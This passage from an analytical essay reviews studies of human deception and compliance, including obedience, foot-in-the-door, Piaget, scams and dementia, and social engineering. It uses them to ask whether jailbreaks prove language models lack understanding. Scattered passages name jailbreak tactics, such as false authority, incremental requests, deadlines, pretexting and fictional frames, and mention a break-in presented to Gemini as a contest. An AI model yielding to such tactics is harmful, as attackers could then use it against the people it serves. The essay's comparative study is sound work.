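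At another hospital, Hofling's team described the same situation to 33 nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would refuse. This group is not strictly comparable to the nurses who received the call, since most of its members were students and all of them answered on paper, without a doctor on the phone. But like Milgram's forecasters, they expected professionals who could see what was wrong with the order to refuse it.

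About half of the 21 nurses said afterwards that they had not noticed the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. They also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when a nurse refused. Hofling's team called their paper *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, and the result is usually explained by deference to doctors, the routine bending of rules and the trouble that refusing could cause, rather than by a lack of medical understanding.

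However, Hofling's team had invented Astroten, so no nurse could know what 20 milligrams of it would do to a patient. A nurse who read on the label that the dose was too high still had to guess how much that mattered, and could reasonably think that the doctor knew better.

In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a version closer to normal hospital practice. They telephoned 18 nurses with an order for an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew. The caller used the name of a real doctor whom they also knew, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only two were prepared to give the overdose. Rank and Jacobson concluded that nurses who know a drug's toxic effects and can talk normally with one another will not give an overdose just because a doctor orders it.

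The small samples alone do not explain the gap. With 18 nurses, the true rate under Rank and Jacobson's conditions could plausibly be as high as a third, which is still far below 21 in 22. Why compliance fell is harder to say, because Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, credits the discussion with colleagues. The nurses' knowledge of Valium seems at least as likely a cause. The doctor's name is the least likely, since a familiar name could just as easily have made the order more convincing.

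This result is a problem for the parity argument. If we know only that a nurse was ready to give the overdose, and both studies were equally likely beforehand, the odds are between eight and nine to one that the nurse was in Hofling's study, because about 95% of nurses complied there and about 11% in the other. Falling for a trick can therefore be fairly strong evidence that the victim was missing something. By comparison, one successful trick on a tax employee in 2004 could multiply the odds that the employee lacked understanding by at most three.

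The fall in compliance need not come from better understanding. A nurse who knows Valium has a better grasp of what a large dose will do, but having a colleague nearby also gives a nurse a way to catch the mistake, perhaps without understanding any more when the telephone rings. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, and the argument against language models depends on the first. A chatbot may be able to describe the effects of an overdose in more detail than many nurses could, but within a conversation it often has no colleague to ask and no number to ring back.

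One of the two nurses who complied in Rank and Jacobson's study may still have understood the order fully. But it would be misleading to cite Hofling's 21 nurses as proof that people who fully understand a request fall for this kind of call nearly every time, because most nurses did not comply when they knew the drug and could check.

Later research suggests that knowledge and having colleagues present don't fully protect people either. Delaloye and colleagues (2020), whose work Simply Psychology also describes, put 48 hospital teams through a simulated emergency with a child. An actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong treatment for the heart rhythm, and exactly half the teams followed the order. Teams whose members challenged one another poorly were more likely to do so. However, the teams had little time and were not treating a real patient.

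For *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses, asking about the last time they had carried out or refused a doctor's order that they felt could harm the patient. In asking this, the researchers assumed that a nurse can see the danger in an order and carry it out anyway.

### The soap survey and the ugly sign

Milgram's participants raised the voltage in small steps, each hardly worse than the one before. In their 1966 paper *Compliance Without Pressure*, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested whether a small first step could raise compliance without a stern experimenter giving orders.

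In the first experiment, a caller who claimed to represent a consumer group asked housewives in Palo Alto, California, a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later the caller asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house, counting and classifying the family's household products. Of the women who had first been asked about soap, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of those who heard only the large request.

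The women's familiarity with the caller seems to explain little of the effect. To test this, Freedman and Fraser had the caller describe the organisation to another group without asking for anything, and 27.8% of them later accepted the visit. Actually doing the small favour seems to matter. In a further group, the caller asked women to take part in the survey but never put the questions to those who agreed, and 33.3% of the group accepted the visit.

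In the second experiment, a researcher asked one group of people to display a three-inch sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, somebody else asked them to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard, where it would hide much of the house. In this group 76% agreed, compared with 16.7% of people who had received no earlier request. When the first request was to sign a petition, or to display a small sign about keeping California beautiful, about 47% agreed to the large sign.

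The 76% figure covers everyone who received the first request, whether or not they agreed to it, as Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* notes. Textbooks sometimes imply that the 76% had all agreed to the small sign first. The soap survey's figure also includes everyone who received the first request. About a third of those women refused the survey and none of the refusers accepted the visit, so nearly 80% of the women who agreed to the survey later accepted the visit. Using that higher figure would exaggerate the effect, because people who agree to surveys may be unusually obliging to begin with. Freedman and Fraser kept the groups comparable by counting everyone.

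Freedman and Fraser suggested that agreeing to a small request changes how people see themselves. Someone who has helped a stranger with one thing starts to feel like a person who does that sort of thing. This explanation doesn't depend on the women misunderstanding what a visit from six men would involve. The researchers also assigned the women to groups at random, so on average each group should have been equally able to understand the large request. Yet one group agreed more than twice as often as another. A difference in understanding could explain this only if answering questions about soap made the later request harder to understand.

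The famous percentages overstate how well the technique usually works. James Dillard and colleagues pooled the experiments in a 1984 meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, and found a correlation of only 0.17 between using the technique and getting agreement, even under the best conditions. If half of all people complied overall, that would mean about 58% complied with the technique and 42% without it. The equivalent correlation is about 0.32 for the soap survey and about 0.6 for the safe-driving sign. The request also had to serve a good cause for the technique to work, which limits what we can learn about fraud from these experiments.

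Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the original procedure in two countries. It worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and ten years later it worked in neither. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that a first request triggers several psychological processes at once. The wish to be consistent, for example, makes a second agreement more likely, but resentment at being pushed makes it less likely, so the technique can fail or even backfire. If gradual requests turned out to work on language models almost every time, these studies would not offer a close human parallel.

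### Late for a sermon

Dr Smith told every nurse that he was in a hurry, so Hofling's experiment cannot show how much the hurry mattered. Darley and Batson (1973) varied the hurry in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*. They sent 40 theology students, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious men pass an injured traveller before a third man stops to help. Others had a topic unrelated to helping. On the way, each student came across a shabbily dressed person slumped by the side of the road.

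The experimenters had varied how much of a hurry the students were in. Of those in little hurry, 63% stopped to help, compared with 45% of those in a moderate hurry and 10% of those in a great hurry, according to the blog Right Attitudes (2015). Whether a student was about to speak on the Good Samaritan made no significant difference. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald objected in 1975 that the data did not justify the often repeated conclusion that thinking about the parable had no effect. With only 40 students, a real effect of the topic could easily have failed to reach significance.

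Darley and Batson offered two explanations for why some students hurried past. Some students' later comments suggested that they had not perceived the scene as calling for a moral decision. Others seemed to have noticed that the person might need help and decided not to stop. These students arrived looking anxious, and Darley and Batson thought they had been torn between the person on the ground and the experimenter who was relying on them. Stanford SPARQ, a research centre that summarises such studies for practical use, likewise suggests that time pressure makes people choose between goals and notice less of their surroundings.

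The idea that some students did not take in the scene is the closest any explanation of these experiments comes to attributing people's failure to a lack of understanding. But the failure concerned only one scene, it may have lasted less than a minute, and Darley and Batson blamed the hurry. Nobody inferred that these students lacked the concept of a person in need, and most of their unhurried classmates stopped.

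The experiment is also only indirectly about urgency as a tactic, because nobody used the deadline to get the students to do something improper, and passing by required no action. Hospital research shows more directly how haste helps a bad request succeed. *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* (2024) describes nurses who normally double-checked doctors' orders, often in pairs, but sometimes skipped the check and fell back on routine when wards were busy. A claimed deadline does not give a language model less time to read a request, so if urgency makes a model comply, it presumably works in some other way.

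### Shortcuts that usually work

Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, drew much of this research together in *Influence* (1984), a book for general readers. He had also trained undercover with salespeople, fundraisers and others who persuade for a living, and he sorted their methods under six principles. People tend to return favours, to stay consistent with what they have already said or done, to copy others, to say yes to people they like, to defer to authority and to want what seems scarce. Researchers have since tried out these principles on language models.

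Three of the principles match tactics in the experiments or in jailbreaks fairly well. False authority relies on people's respect for real authority, incremental commitment relies on consistency, and a deadline makes an opportunity seem scarce. Pretexting and fictional frames match no single principle, probably because they change what the victim believes about the situation and can then draw on any of the six. Other psychologists have complained that the scheme fits some techniques badly, especially those that play on emotion, and they still disagree about why particular techniques work.

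Early in the book, Cialdini describes a mother turkey that will look after almost anything that makes the cheeping sound of a chick. She will even gather up a stuffed polecat, though polecats are her natural enemy, while a recorder inside it plays the sound. Cialdini thought that a single cue can also set off more or less automatic responses in people. A critic of language models might welcome this idea, since it resembles the charge that a model reacts to the form of a request without grasping what it means.

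But Cialdini argued that people respond this way because they rely on cues that are right most of the time, since nobody has the time or knowledge to examine every purchase or instruction from scratch. In one of his examples, a shop in Arizona could not sell some turquoise jewellery. The owner left a note telling an assistant to halve the price, but the assistant misread it and doubled the price, and tourists bought all the jewellery. Cialdini's explanation was that the tourists knew little about turquoise and took a high price as a sign of quality. That is a reasonable rule for someone who cannot judge the stones, because better things usually cost more.

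On this account, someone can be fooled by following a sensible rule in a case where it fails. The account also explains the difference between the two groups of nurses. Those who had never heard of Astroten could not judge the dose for themselves and relied on the rule that doctors know about drugs, while those who knew Valium needed the rule less. A person's knowledge of the subject therefore affects how easily a false cue works, but someone who follows the cue may still fully understand the request.

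Cialdini expected people to need their shortcuts more as life became faster and more complicated, so he wanted readers to keep using them and to retaliate against anyone who faked the cues. For example, readers could boycott products whose makers passed off actors' scripted praise as unrehearsed interviews with ordinary customers.

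## Cases where being fooled was read as a lack of understanding, 1970s to 2020s

Specialists have treated being easily misled as a sign of a lack of understanding in at least three groups: young children, people with intellectual disabilities, and old people who may be developing dementia. They usually relied on more evidence than one successful trick. The conclusion about children is the most disputed, because psychologists found in the 1970s that adults had been misleading the children without meaning to.

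### Children and the repeated question

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget tested whether young children understand that rearranging objects does not change how many there are. In his best-known test, an adult lays out two rows of counters, equally long and evenly spaced, and asks whether one row has more or both have the same number. The child says they have the same number. While the child watches, the adult spreads out one of the rows and repeats the question. Most children under six answer that the longer row has more. In another version, the adult pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, narrow one and asks whether the amount has changed. According to Simply Psychology, children usually succeed at about age seven.

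Piaget called the understanding these children lacked "conservation", and thought they had not yet developed the logical operations behind it. He did not set out to trick anyone, but his reasoning has the same form as the inference from susceptibility. He reasoned that a child who understood number would not judge it by the length of a row, so these children, who did, must not understand it. Many psychologists agreed with him. Gelman (1978) wrote in *Cognitive Development* that they saw a child of five or younger as "remarkably inept".

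However, the test asks the child the same question twice, and adults do not normally repeat a question a minute after getting a correct answer. In 1974 Susan Rose and Marion Blank asked the question only once, after the change. Six-year-olds were then more likely to answer correctly, as ShortCutsTV (2011) explains in a teaching guide to a later experiment by Judith Samuel and Peter Bryant.

Samuel and Bryant gave 12 trials each to 252 children between about five and eight. The five-year-olds made 8.5 mistakes on average when the adult asked twice and 7.3 when the adult asked once. Other five-year-olds saw only the final arrangement and made 8.6 mistakes, which suggests that the children who heard one question were using what they had seen before the change. The eight-year-olds made 1.7 mistakes with two questions and 1.3 with one. The repeated question misled some children, but age made a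 far bigger difference, and most of the five-year-olds' answers were wrong either way.

James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson, also in 1974, thought the problem might lie in the other half of the procedure, the adult's deliberate rearrangement. They introduced a "naughty" teddy bear that liked to escape from its box and spoil games. Once a child had agreed that the rows were equal, the adult, acting surprised, made the bear escape and disturb one of them. The adult then repeated the question, now with an obvious reason to ask again. Of 80 children aged four to six, about 62% answered correctly after the bear disturbed the row, compared with about 16% after an adult moved the counters on purpose. JoVE reports a similar gap, 62% against 12%, from a demonstration with 20 children.

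When an adult carefully stretches a row and then asks about it, a child may assume that the question is now about length, or may take the second question as a hint that the first answer was wrong. In both cases the child has misread the adult, but may understand number perfectly well.

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions*, tested whether children treat a neutral follow-up question as a hint. Four- and five-year-olds guessed which of two cups hid a sticker, and an adult then asked in a neutral voice whether that was their final guess. When the adult had looked under the cups, 14 of 22 children changed their answer. When the adult had not looked, and so could not have been hinting, 7 of 22 did. In a second experiment, the counts were 12 of 18 and 6 of 18. The samples were small, but the children were not switching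 at random. In the second experiment's practice rounds, none of them abandoned a guess that the adult had confirmed.

Bonawitz and colleagues also looked at recorded conversations between mothers and young children. Among the answers that mothers responded to and the researchers could check, mothers repeated or reopened the question after 35% of the wrong ones but only 8% of the right ones. When a child in such a home hears a question again, the odds that the first answer was wrong become more than four times higher, so it is sensible for the child to change it.

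The children in the sticker game, however, were guessing, so they had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the hint. In Piaget's test, a child who is sure that moving counters cannot change their number has a good reason to keep the first answer. Children who change their answer on Piaget's test may therefore understand conservation better than Piaget thought, but not well enough to be confident of it.

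Other psychologists thought the bear had made the test too easy. In 1986 Chris Moore and Douglas Frye had the bear add or remove a counter, and children did worse at noticing the change. Some children who succeeded in the original experiment may therefore have been watching the bear and repeating their first answer. Paul Light and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own experiment. When the adult changed containers because the first one had a dangerously chipped rim, 70% of children said the amount was still the same, compared with 5% in the ordinary test. Light came to suspect that the adult, by giving this excuse, had signalled to children that the change was unimportant. If so, the adult had prompted their correct answers, much as the adults in Piaget's experiments had prompted other children's mistakes.

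A trick can also reveal understanding that a question misses. In experiments from the early 1970s, Gelman taught young children that a plate with three toy mice was the winner and a plate with two was the loser. She then secretly changed the winning plate while it was covered. Children as young as three were surprised when a mouse was missing and looked for it, but they still treated the plate as the winner when only the spacing had changed. They might not have managed this with ten counters, but with three mice they showed the understanding of number that Piaget's test suggested they lacked.

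Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) wrote in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts* that nobody seriously doubted that preschool children failed the standard tests, and that the dispute was over what the failures meant. They reviewed studies that had given the same children several of Piaget's tests and found that success on one was often a poor guide to success on another. For example, most children conserve number by six or seven, but not until nine or ten do they reliably say that a bunch of six roses and four tulips contains more flowers than roses. Gelman and Baillargeon acknowledged that Piaget had never claimed that all these abilities arrive together, but they concluded that psychologists should describe a child's thinking one subject at a time. Their conclusion is a reason not to infer a general lack of understanding from a single failure.

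### Trusting someone who keeps lying

The adults in Piaget's experiments misled children by accident, but other psychologists have deliberately lied to children many times in a row to see when the children would stop believing them.

In 1999 Couillard and Woodward had an adult repeatedly point to the wrong hiding place. Preschool children kept following the pointing finger, but they did better at learning to avoid the wrong place when the adult put a marker there instead. Vikram Jaswal and colleagues found a sharper difference in 2010. An adult hid a sticker under one of two cups and told three-year-olds that it was under the other. Each child played eight times and could keep the sticker by finding it. Nine of the 16 children looked under the wrong cup every time. With a second group, the adult silently placed an arrow on the empty cup, and these children soon learned to choose the other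 one.

The children in the second group were the same age and had to learn the same rule, to look in the cup that the adult did not indicate, and they learned it quickly. Their success largely rules out the explanations that three-year-olds can't grasp that a person may mislead them, or can't learn from failure. Jaswal concluded that three-year-olds have a specific bias towards believing what people say, and a further experiment found the bias stronger when the children could see the speaker as well as hear the voice. Most of what parents tell a small child is true, so the bias saves a lot of checking. Cialdini defended the shortcuts that adults use in much the same way.

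Jaswal kept the problem the same and changed only how the deceiver presented it. This would be a good way to learn what a victim's failure means. Children who succeed in one version and fail in the other understand at least what both versions require.

The bias weakens with age. Children over six are more likely than four- and five-year-olds to check an adult's surprising claim for themselves, according to *Older children more likely to effectively test surprising claims made by adults*, a summary from the Society for Research in Child Development. Older children presumably know more about when adults are wrong, which is a kind of understanding about adults rather than stickers.

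### Gullibility as a symptom

Stephen Greenspan, an American psychologist, argued for decades that gullibility is a central sign of intellectual disability. The problems in IQ tests are not designed to deceive, so he thought the tests missed the greatest danger to people with intellectual disabilities, which is that they often cannot tell when someone is using them. For example, a young man may understand that he is carrying a bag through a shop door but have no idea why his new friends want him to do it.

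Greenspan distinguished credulity, a readiness to believe things on weak evidence, from gullibility, which shows in what people do. He defined gullibility as a pattern of being duped repeatedly, in different settings and despite warning signs, so a single loss would not qualify.

Diagnostic manuals have adopted part of his case. To diagnose intellectual disability, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities requires significant limitations in both intellectual functioning and adaptive behaviour (the conceptual, social and practical skills of everyday life), according to the definition quoted in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*. Since 2002 the association's manual has listed gullibility among the social skills to consider. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, published in 2013, describes gullibility as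 a common feature of intellectual disability, and its account of the mild form mentions a poor understanding of social risk together with the danger of being manipulated. DSM-5 did not make gullibility a separate criterion, and a clinician could not make the diagnosis under either manual just because someone had fallen for a trick.

In the United States, whether being fooled shows a lack of understanding can affect whether a defendant is executed. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that states may not execute people with intellectual disabilities, and when a defendant's IQ is close to the usual cut-off, evidence of everyday judgment may decide the case.

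Greenspan's book *Annals of Gullibility* came out in December 2008. That month, police arrested Bernard Madoff, a New York financier who had been paying old investors with new investors' money, and Greenspan discovered that he had lost a good part of his retirement savings through a fund that invested with Madoff. In the *Wall Street Journal* a few weeks later, he blamed his ignorance of finance and his reluctance to do anything about it. Until then, he had done well by finding advisers who knew more than he did and trusting them.

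Greenspan's case shows that even an expert on how people get fooled can be fooled. It supports the parity argument less than it seems to, because he said he had not understood the investment. Still, nobody took his loss as a sign of intellectual disability. His career was evidence to the contrary, and thousands of other investors, many of them financial professionals, had made the same mistake.

*Financial frauds' victim profiles in developing countries* calls gullibility "a form of stupidity", which it defines as going ahead with something dangerous despite warning signs. Assessors of mental capacity have occasionally relied on a hypothetical trick. *Interpersonal influences on decision-making capacity*, a study of court judgments, quotes an assessor who believed that a woman would have signed over all her assets in return for help in meeting a celebrity. The assessor also had other evidence,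 including that fellow patients had got her to overpay for things. *Citizenship, Vulnerability and Mental Incapacity in England, 1900–1960s* describes how, earlier, between the 1920s and 1940s, English officials sometimes treated people with no current diagnosis as incapable because they were vulnerable.

### Scams as an early sign of dementia

The best evidence that susceptibility to scams can reveal something about a person's mind comes from research on ageing. In 2019 Patricia Boyle and colleagues at Rush University in Chicago published a study of 935 people, mostly in their 70s and 80s, who did not have dementia at the start. The researchers measured each person's scam awareness, then repeated cognitive tests every year for about six years. Rush University's *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia* reports that 152 of them developed Alzheimer's dementia, and that people with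 low scam awareness had twice the risk of those with high awareness. Autopsies of 264 participants who died found more of the brain changes typical of Alzheimer's disease in those with lower scam awareness.

The study measured awareness with a short questionnaire. The Penn Memory Center lists its five statements, which include "I answer the telephone whenever it rings", even when the caller is unknown, and "If something sounds too good to be true, it usually is". Participants rated their agreement on a seven-point scale. Each point of lower awareness was associated with a 56% higher rate of Alzheimer's dementia (plausible range 21% to 101%), according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia* (2019). Jason Karlawish, a doctor at the Penn centre, pointed out in an editorial that the study did not show whether the people with poor scores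 had ever lost money to a scam.

Doubling a risk can still leave it fairly low. If, for illustration, half of the 935 people had low awareness and half had high awareness, about 22% of the low-awareness group and 11% of the high-awareness group would have developed Alzheimer's dementia by the end of the study. Boyle told the Associated Press (2019) that mistakes over money did not necessarily mean that someone would develop it. OrthoAtlanta's *Financial Scammers Often Prey on People With Early Dementia* also reports Boyle's view that falling for one scam is not enough to suggest dementia, though a pattern of talking to any caller and readily giving strangers personal information might worry a family.

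Boyle, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease*, then examined when dementia begins. They followed 1,092 people for an average of five years, and 188 developed Alzheimer's dementia. Their model estimated an average age of onset of 90.9 for people highly susceptible to scams and 98.2 for people with low susceptibility. The second figure is something of an extrapolation, since the people who developed the disease were 89.5 on average at diagnosis. The participants came from the same Chicago project as in 2019, so the later study does not independently confirm the earlier one.

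The gap was almost as large among the 770 people who had no cognitive impairment when the study started, at 93.6 years against 100.2. Measuring susceptibility therefore gave the researchers information that 19 cognitive tests had not. Boyle and colleagues suggest that resisting a scam takes several abilities at once, such as detecting bad intentions and staying calm under pressure, and that early disease can weaken this combination before it affects memory. They describe the result as compromised judgment. If they are right, these people could still understand what a caller was asking for. The researchers add that their questionnaire may not be the best way to predict what will happen to an individual.

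People with more cognitive impairment are not always more susceptible to scams. *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* (Ueno, Daiku and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 101 older people in Japan, about half of whom had some cognitive decline. Among those with decline, people with better cognitive scores were more vulnerable. The researchers suggest that people with moderate or severe decline may be safer because they have trouble understanding the scam. Maurer's con men said the same about marks too dull to follow the story.

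This finding needs confirming. The researchers measured vulnerability with a questionnaire whose original nine statements were barely correlated, and they had to drop some. A 2026 study, *Practical judgment in aging*, compared three groups totaling 93 people, who were unimpaired, worried about their memory or mildly impaired, and found no significant difference in susceptibility to scams. But if Ueno and colleagues are even partly right, not falling for a complicated scam doesn't prove understanding either.

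Nearly all of this research shares the weakness that Karlawish noticed. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, also from 2026, explains that researchers often use questionnaires instead of measuring actual victimisation because older people under-report fraud. To learn what being fooled shows about a victim, researchers have to try to fool people.

### How much one trick can tell a clinician

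Doctors and psychologists who treat susceptibility to deception as a symptom know roughly how other people of the patient's age behave, and can often learn from relatives how the patient used to behave. A retired accountant who starts sending money to strangers therefore worries them more than someone who has always been careless. They also have tests that don't involve deception. In the Chicago studies, a diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia required a history of cognitive decline and impairment in memory and at least one other area, and was made without the scam questionnaire. Critics who judge a language model's understanding by a jailbreak would need similar comparisons.

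An example with invented numbers shows why other people's behaviour matters. A clinic sees 1,000 people, 100 of whom can no longer manage their own money. Researchers try two tricks on all 1,000: a polished call from a fake bank, which fools most people, and an offer to sell them the town hall for cash.

| Invented figures | Fake bank call | Town hall offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fooled, of the 100 who cannot manage money | 90 | 60 |
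| Fooled, of the 900 who can | 630 | 27 |
| Total fooled | 720 | 87 |
| Share of those fooled who cannot manage money | 12.5% | 69% |

Before either trick, the chance that a given patient cannot manage money is 10%. Falling for the fake bank call raises it only to 12.5%, because the call fools seven in ten patients who can manage money as well as nine in ten who cannot, and the first group is far larger. Falling for the town hall offer raises the chance to 69%, although that offer fools fewer of the patients who cannot manage money.

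As with the tax employees, the ratio of the two rates of being fooled measures how strong the evidence is. For the bank call, the ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, which changes the starting odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 7. For the town hall, the ratio is 0.6/0.03, or 20, which changes the same starting odds to 20 to 9.

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) collected data on something close to the bank call. They invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and had an agent telephone 644 older people in the Chicago project about suspicious activity on their retirement benefits. They also sent letters, and emails where they had an address. They had approval to do this without asking for fresh consent. The participants averaged 86 years of age and 16 years of schooling.

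Only 203 people answered the phone or called the agency's number. Of these, 97 were sceptical and gave no information. The other 106 raised no doubts or gave the agent information, and the researchers counted them as fooled. This definition is broad, but nearly three-quarters of the 106 did provide personal information.

Fifteen of those 106 people had dementia, compared with four of the 97 sceptics. The call therefore fooled 15 of the 19 people with dementia whom it reached (79%) and 91 of the 184 without it (49%), a ratio of about 1.6. About 9% of all the people reached had dementia, compared with 14% of those who fell for the call, a difference much like that for the fake bank in the invented example. Six out of seven of the people it fooled did not have dementia.

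Seeing through the call was slightly better evidence, lowering the chance of dementia from about 9% to 4% and dividing the odds by about 2.4. Only 19 people on the phone had dementia, so both figures are rough. People who never responded had dementia about as often as people who fell for the call (14.3% against 14.2%), so a doctor who knew only that a patient had fallen for it would have learned about as much as from knowing that the patient had never responded.

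## Social engineering of skilled people, 1990s to 2026

### A colleague with computer trouble

In March 2000 Kevin Mitnick, a hacker who had recently spent nearly five years in jail, told a US Senate committee that he had got into many computer systems mostly by telephone. In *the testimony of an ex-hacker*, an edited record of the hearing, Mitnick describes calls he made before 1992 to employees of the IRS and the Social Security Administration. From the first calls he learned which computer system held the information he wanted and what commands the staff used to get it. Once he could talk like an insider, he rang other employees, posed as a colleague with computer trouble and persuaded them to run the commands for him.

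The people Mitnick deceived were often good at their jobs. Lemos (2000), reporting on a talk he gave to hackers that summer, listed administrators, security staff and phone operators among those who had trusted him. The tax agency trick required an employee who knew how to run the commands. Mitnick also told the senators that he once called Motorola on impulse as he left work, and that by the time he had walked home, 15 or 20 minutes later, someone there had sent him the source code for one of the company's phones.

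Mitnick called people the "weakest link" in computer security and wanted organisations to train them. He thought they didn't realise that a caller might be manipulating them. His warning seems to have had little effect at the IRS. The following year, most of the employees in the auditors' first test there agreed to change their passwords.

For *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* (2018), Jan-Willem Bullee, then at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, and colleagues took 74 stories like Mitnick's from four books by social engineers. They split each attack into single exchanges between attacker and target and looked for Cialdini's six principles of persuasion. Authority appeared considerably more often than the other five. *How social engineers use persuasion principles during vishing attacks* (2020) examined 86 real telephone attacks and found that authority, distraction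 and social proof (pointing to what other people do) were among the most common principles.

But social engineers choose which stories to tell, and they have little reason to write about the people who hung up on them. Their favourite principle might be the most effective one, or just the first that comes to mind.

### Asking for the office keys

Researchers have to count refusals as well as successes to find out what works. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullee, Montoya and colleagues (2015) had 31 people play the part of offenders, visit 118 employees in their offices and follow a script to ask for the office key. The researchers had warned a randomly chosen half of the staff about social engineering beforehand. Of the warned employees, 37.0% handed over the key, compared with 62.5% of those who had received no warning.

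Half of the visitors claimed some kind of authority, and this made no significant difference, though with so few employees the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, a stranger could evidently get a key more than half the time without claiming authority, the principle that features most in social engineers' own stories.

Bullee and colleagues chose at random whom to warn, so we can calculate directly from their figures how much one successful trick reveals about what the victim knew. If we know only that someone in the experiment handed over a key, the odds that this person had not been warned rise from even to about 1.7 to 1, or 63%. Being tricked was therefore only slight evidence of missing knowledge in this experiment, where the warning covered exactly this kind of trick. More than a third of the people who had been warned still handed over the key.

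A later analysis, *Physical Location of Smart Key Activators*, puts the share of employees who gave up their keys at 58.6% and finds no difference between women and men. Some handed over their whole bunch, including their home and car keys, according to the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017). Bullee also sent a phishing email to almost 600 employees. When it had a generic greeting, 19.3% replied with personal details or otherwise responded, compared with 28.9% when it addressed them by name. Using the name raised the response rate by about half, although it didn't make the request any harder to understand.

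People underestimate how often these tricks work. In CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, Bullee reports that 3% of Dutch academics surveyed said they would give their office key to a stranger. None said they would install software for an unknown caller, but 40% of employees who got such a call without any training did so. The survey and the experiments involved different people, so the comparison is only rough. Still, the academics made the same mistake as the people who predicted the results of Milgram's and Hofling's experiments. Someone who reads about a scam in a questionnaire already knows it is a scam, while an employee facing one deals with a stranger who seems to have a reason for asking.

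### A policeman on the line

In April 2004 a man phoned a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, and told Donna Summers, an assistant manager, that he was a police officer investigating a theft. His description of the thief seemed to fit Louise Ogborn, an 18-year-old employee. The Kentucky Court of Appeals' *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn* (2009) describes what followed. The caller said Ogborn could either let her managers search her in the office or go to the police station under arrest, and she chose the office. On his instructions, Summers had her undress gradually and then took her clothes and phone out of the room. The caller then told Summers to have her fiancé come in and watch Ogborn, and over nearly two hours he directed the fiancé to humiliate and sexually assault her.

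The call combined false authority with incremental commitment. It began with something a manager might properly do, helping the police with a theft, and each order went somewhat further than the last. Two employees who came in partway through reacted differently. A cook spoke to the caller for several minutes, told Summers in strong language that this was unacceptable, and went back to work without doing anything more. Hours later a maintenance worker took the phone, and he and some colleagues realised the call was a hoax.

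Neither man had taken the earlier steps, which may be why they could see how far things had gone. But they also weren't managers and had less reason to feel responsible for the investigation. We can't tell from one restaurant which difference mattered.

We also don't know how often the hoax failed. It succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone between 1994 and 2004, but nobody counted the managers who hung up. Without that count, we can't tell whether almost anyone might obey or whether the caller kept trying until he reached someone unusual.

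Ogborn and Summers sued McDonald's, and the case produced three accounts of what had gone wrong. The expert witnesses agreed that people have a strong instinct to obey anyone who seems to be in authority, much as Milgram's participants did. The company's lawyers blamed the managers' poor judgment, according to the ABA Journal's *$6.1 M Award in McDonald's Strip Search*. The jury blamed the caller and the company equally, because the company's legal department had known about earlier hoaxes and had not warned the restaurants. It found that Summers and another assistant manager were not negligent and awarded Summers damages. The appeal judges cut her award but agreed that the evidence pointed to the company's failure to warn its restaurants.

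These criticisms are serious, but none implies that Summers did not know what it meant to take away a teenager's clothes. She was wrong about who was calling, and apparently about what a police officer may order by telephone. The criminal courts did not treat the hoax as a full excuse. Her fiancé went to prison, and Summers accepted a conviction for a misdemeanour without admitting guilt. A jury later acquitted the man accused of making the call.

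### A prank at the airport

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared VX, a nerve agent, on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's international airport. He died on the way to hospital. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they had thought they were filming a prank for a hidden-camera show. Men they took for producers had paid them to play similar pranks on strangers with harmless liquids.

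On this account, the men built up the fiction over several weeks, and each harmless prank made the next easier to believe. Like Orne and Evans's participants, the women would have had a reason to expect no harm, because the earlier pranks had caused none. The hacker who presented a real break-in to Gemini as a contest did not need to stage earlier contests.

If the women were telling the truth, they did not understand what they were doing, because they had been deceived about the act itself, as in a successful plea of *non est factum*. But they lacked only one fact about a liquid, and they could not have worked it out even with a perfect understanding of what poison does.

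The Malaysian prosecutors charged the women with murder and said that nobody had fooled them. In August 2018 the judge found enough evidence of a conspiracy with four North Korean men to make the women present a defence. He considered it incriminating that both had hurried off to wash their hands. But Doan went back to the same airport two days after the killing, which an assassin would be unlikely to do, and police arrested her there. In March 2019 the prosecutors dropped the charge against Siti Aisyah without explaining why. Doan pleaded guilty the following month to causing hurt by dangerous means, and her lawyer told the court that the North Koreans had exploited her weaknesses. No court decided whether the prank story was true.

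The two sides' interests were the reverse of those in the dispute over language models. The women's lawyers needed to show that the women had been deceived, because someone deceived about the nature of a killing is not a murderer. Whether a cleverer person would have seen through the prank was hardly relevant.

### Jet lag and a newsletter

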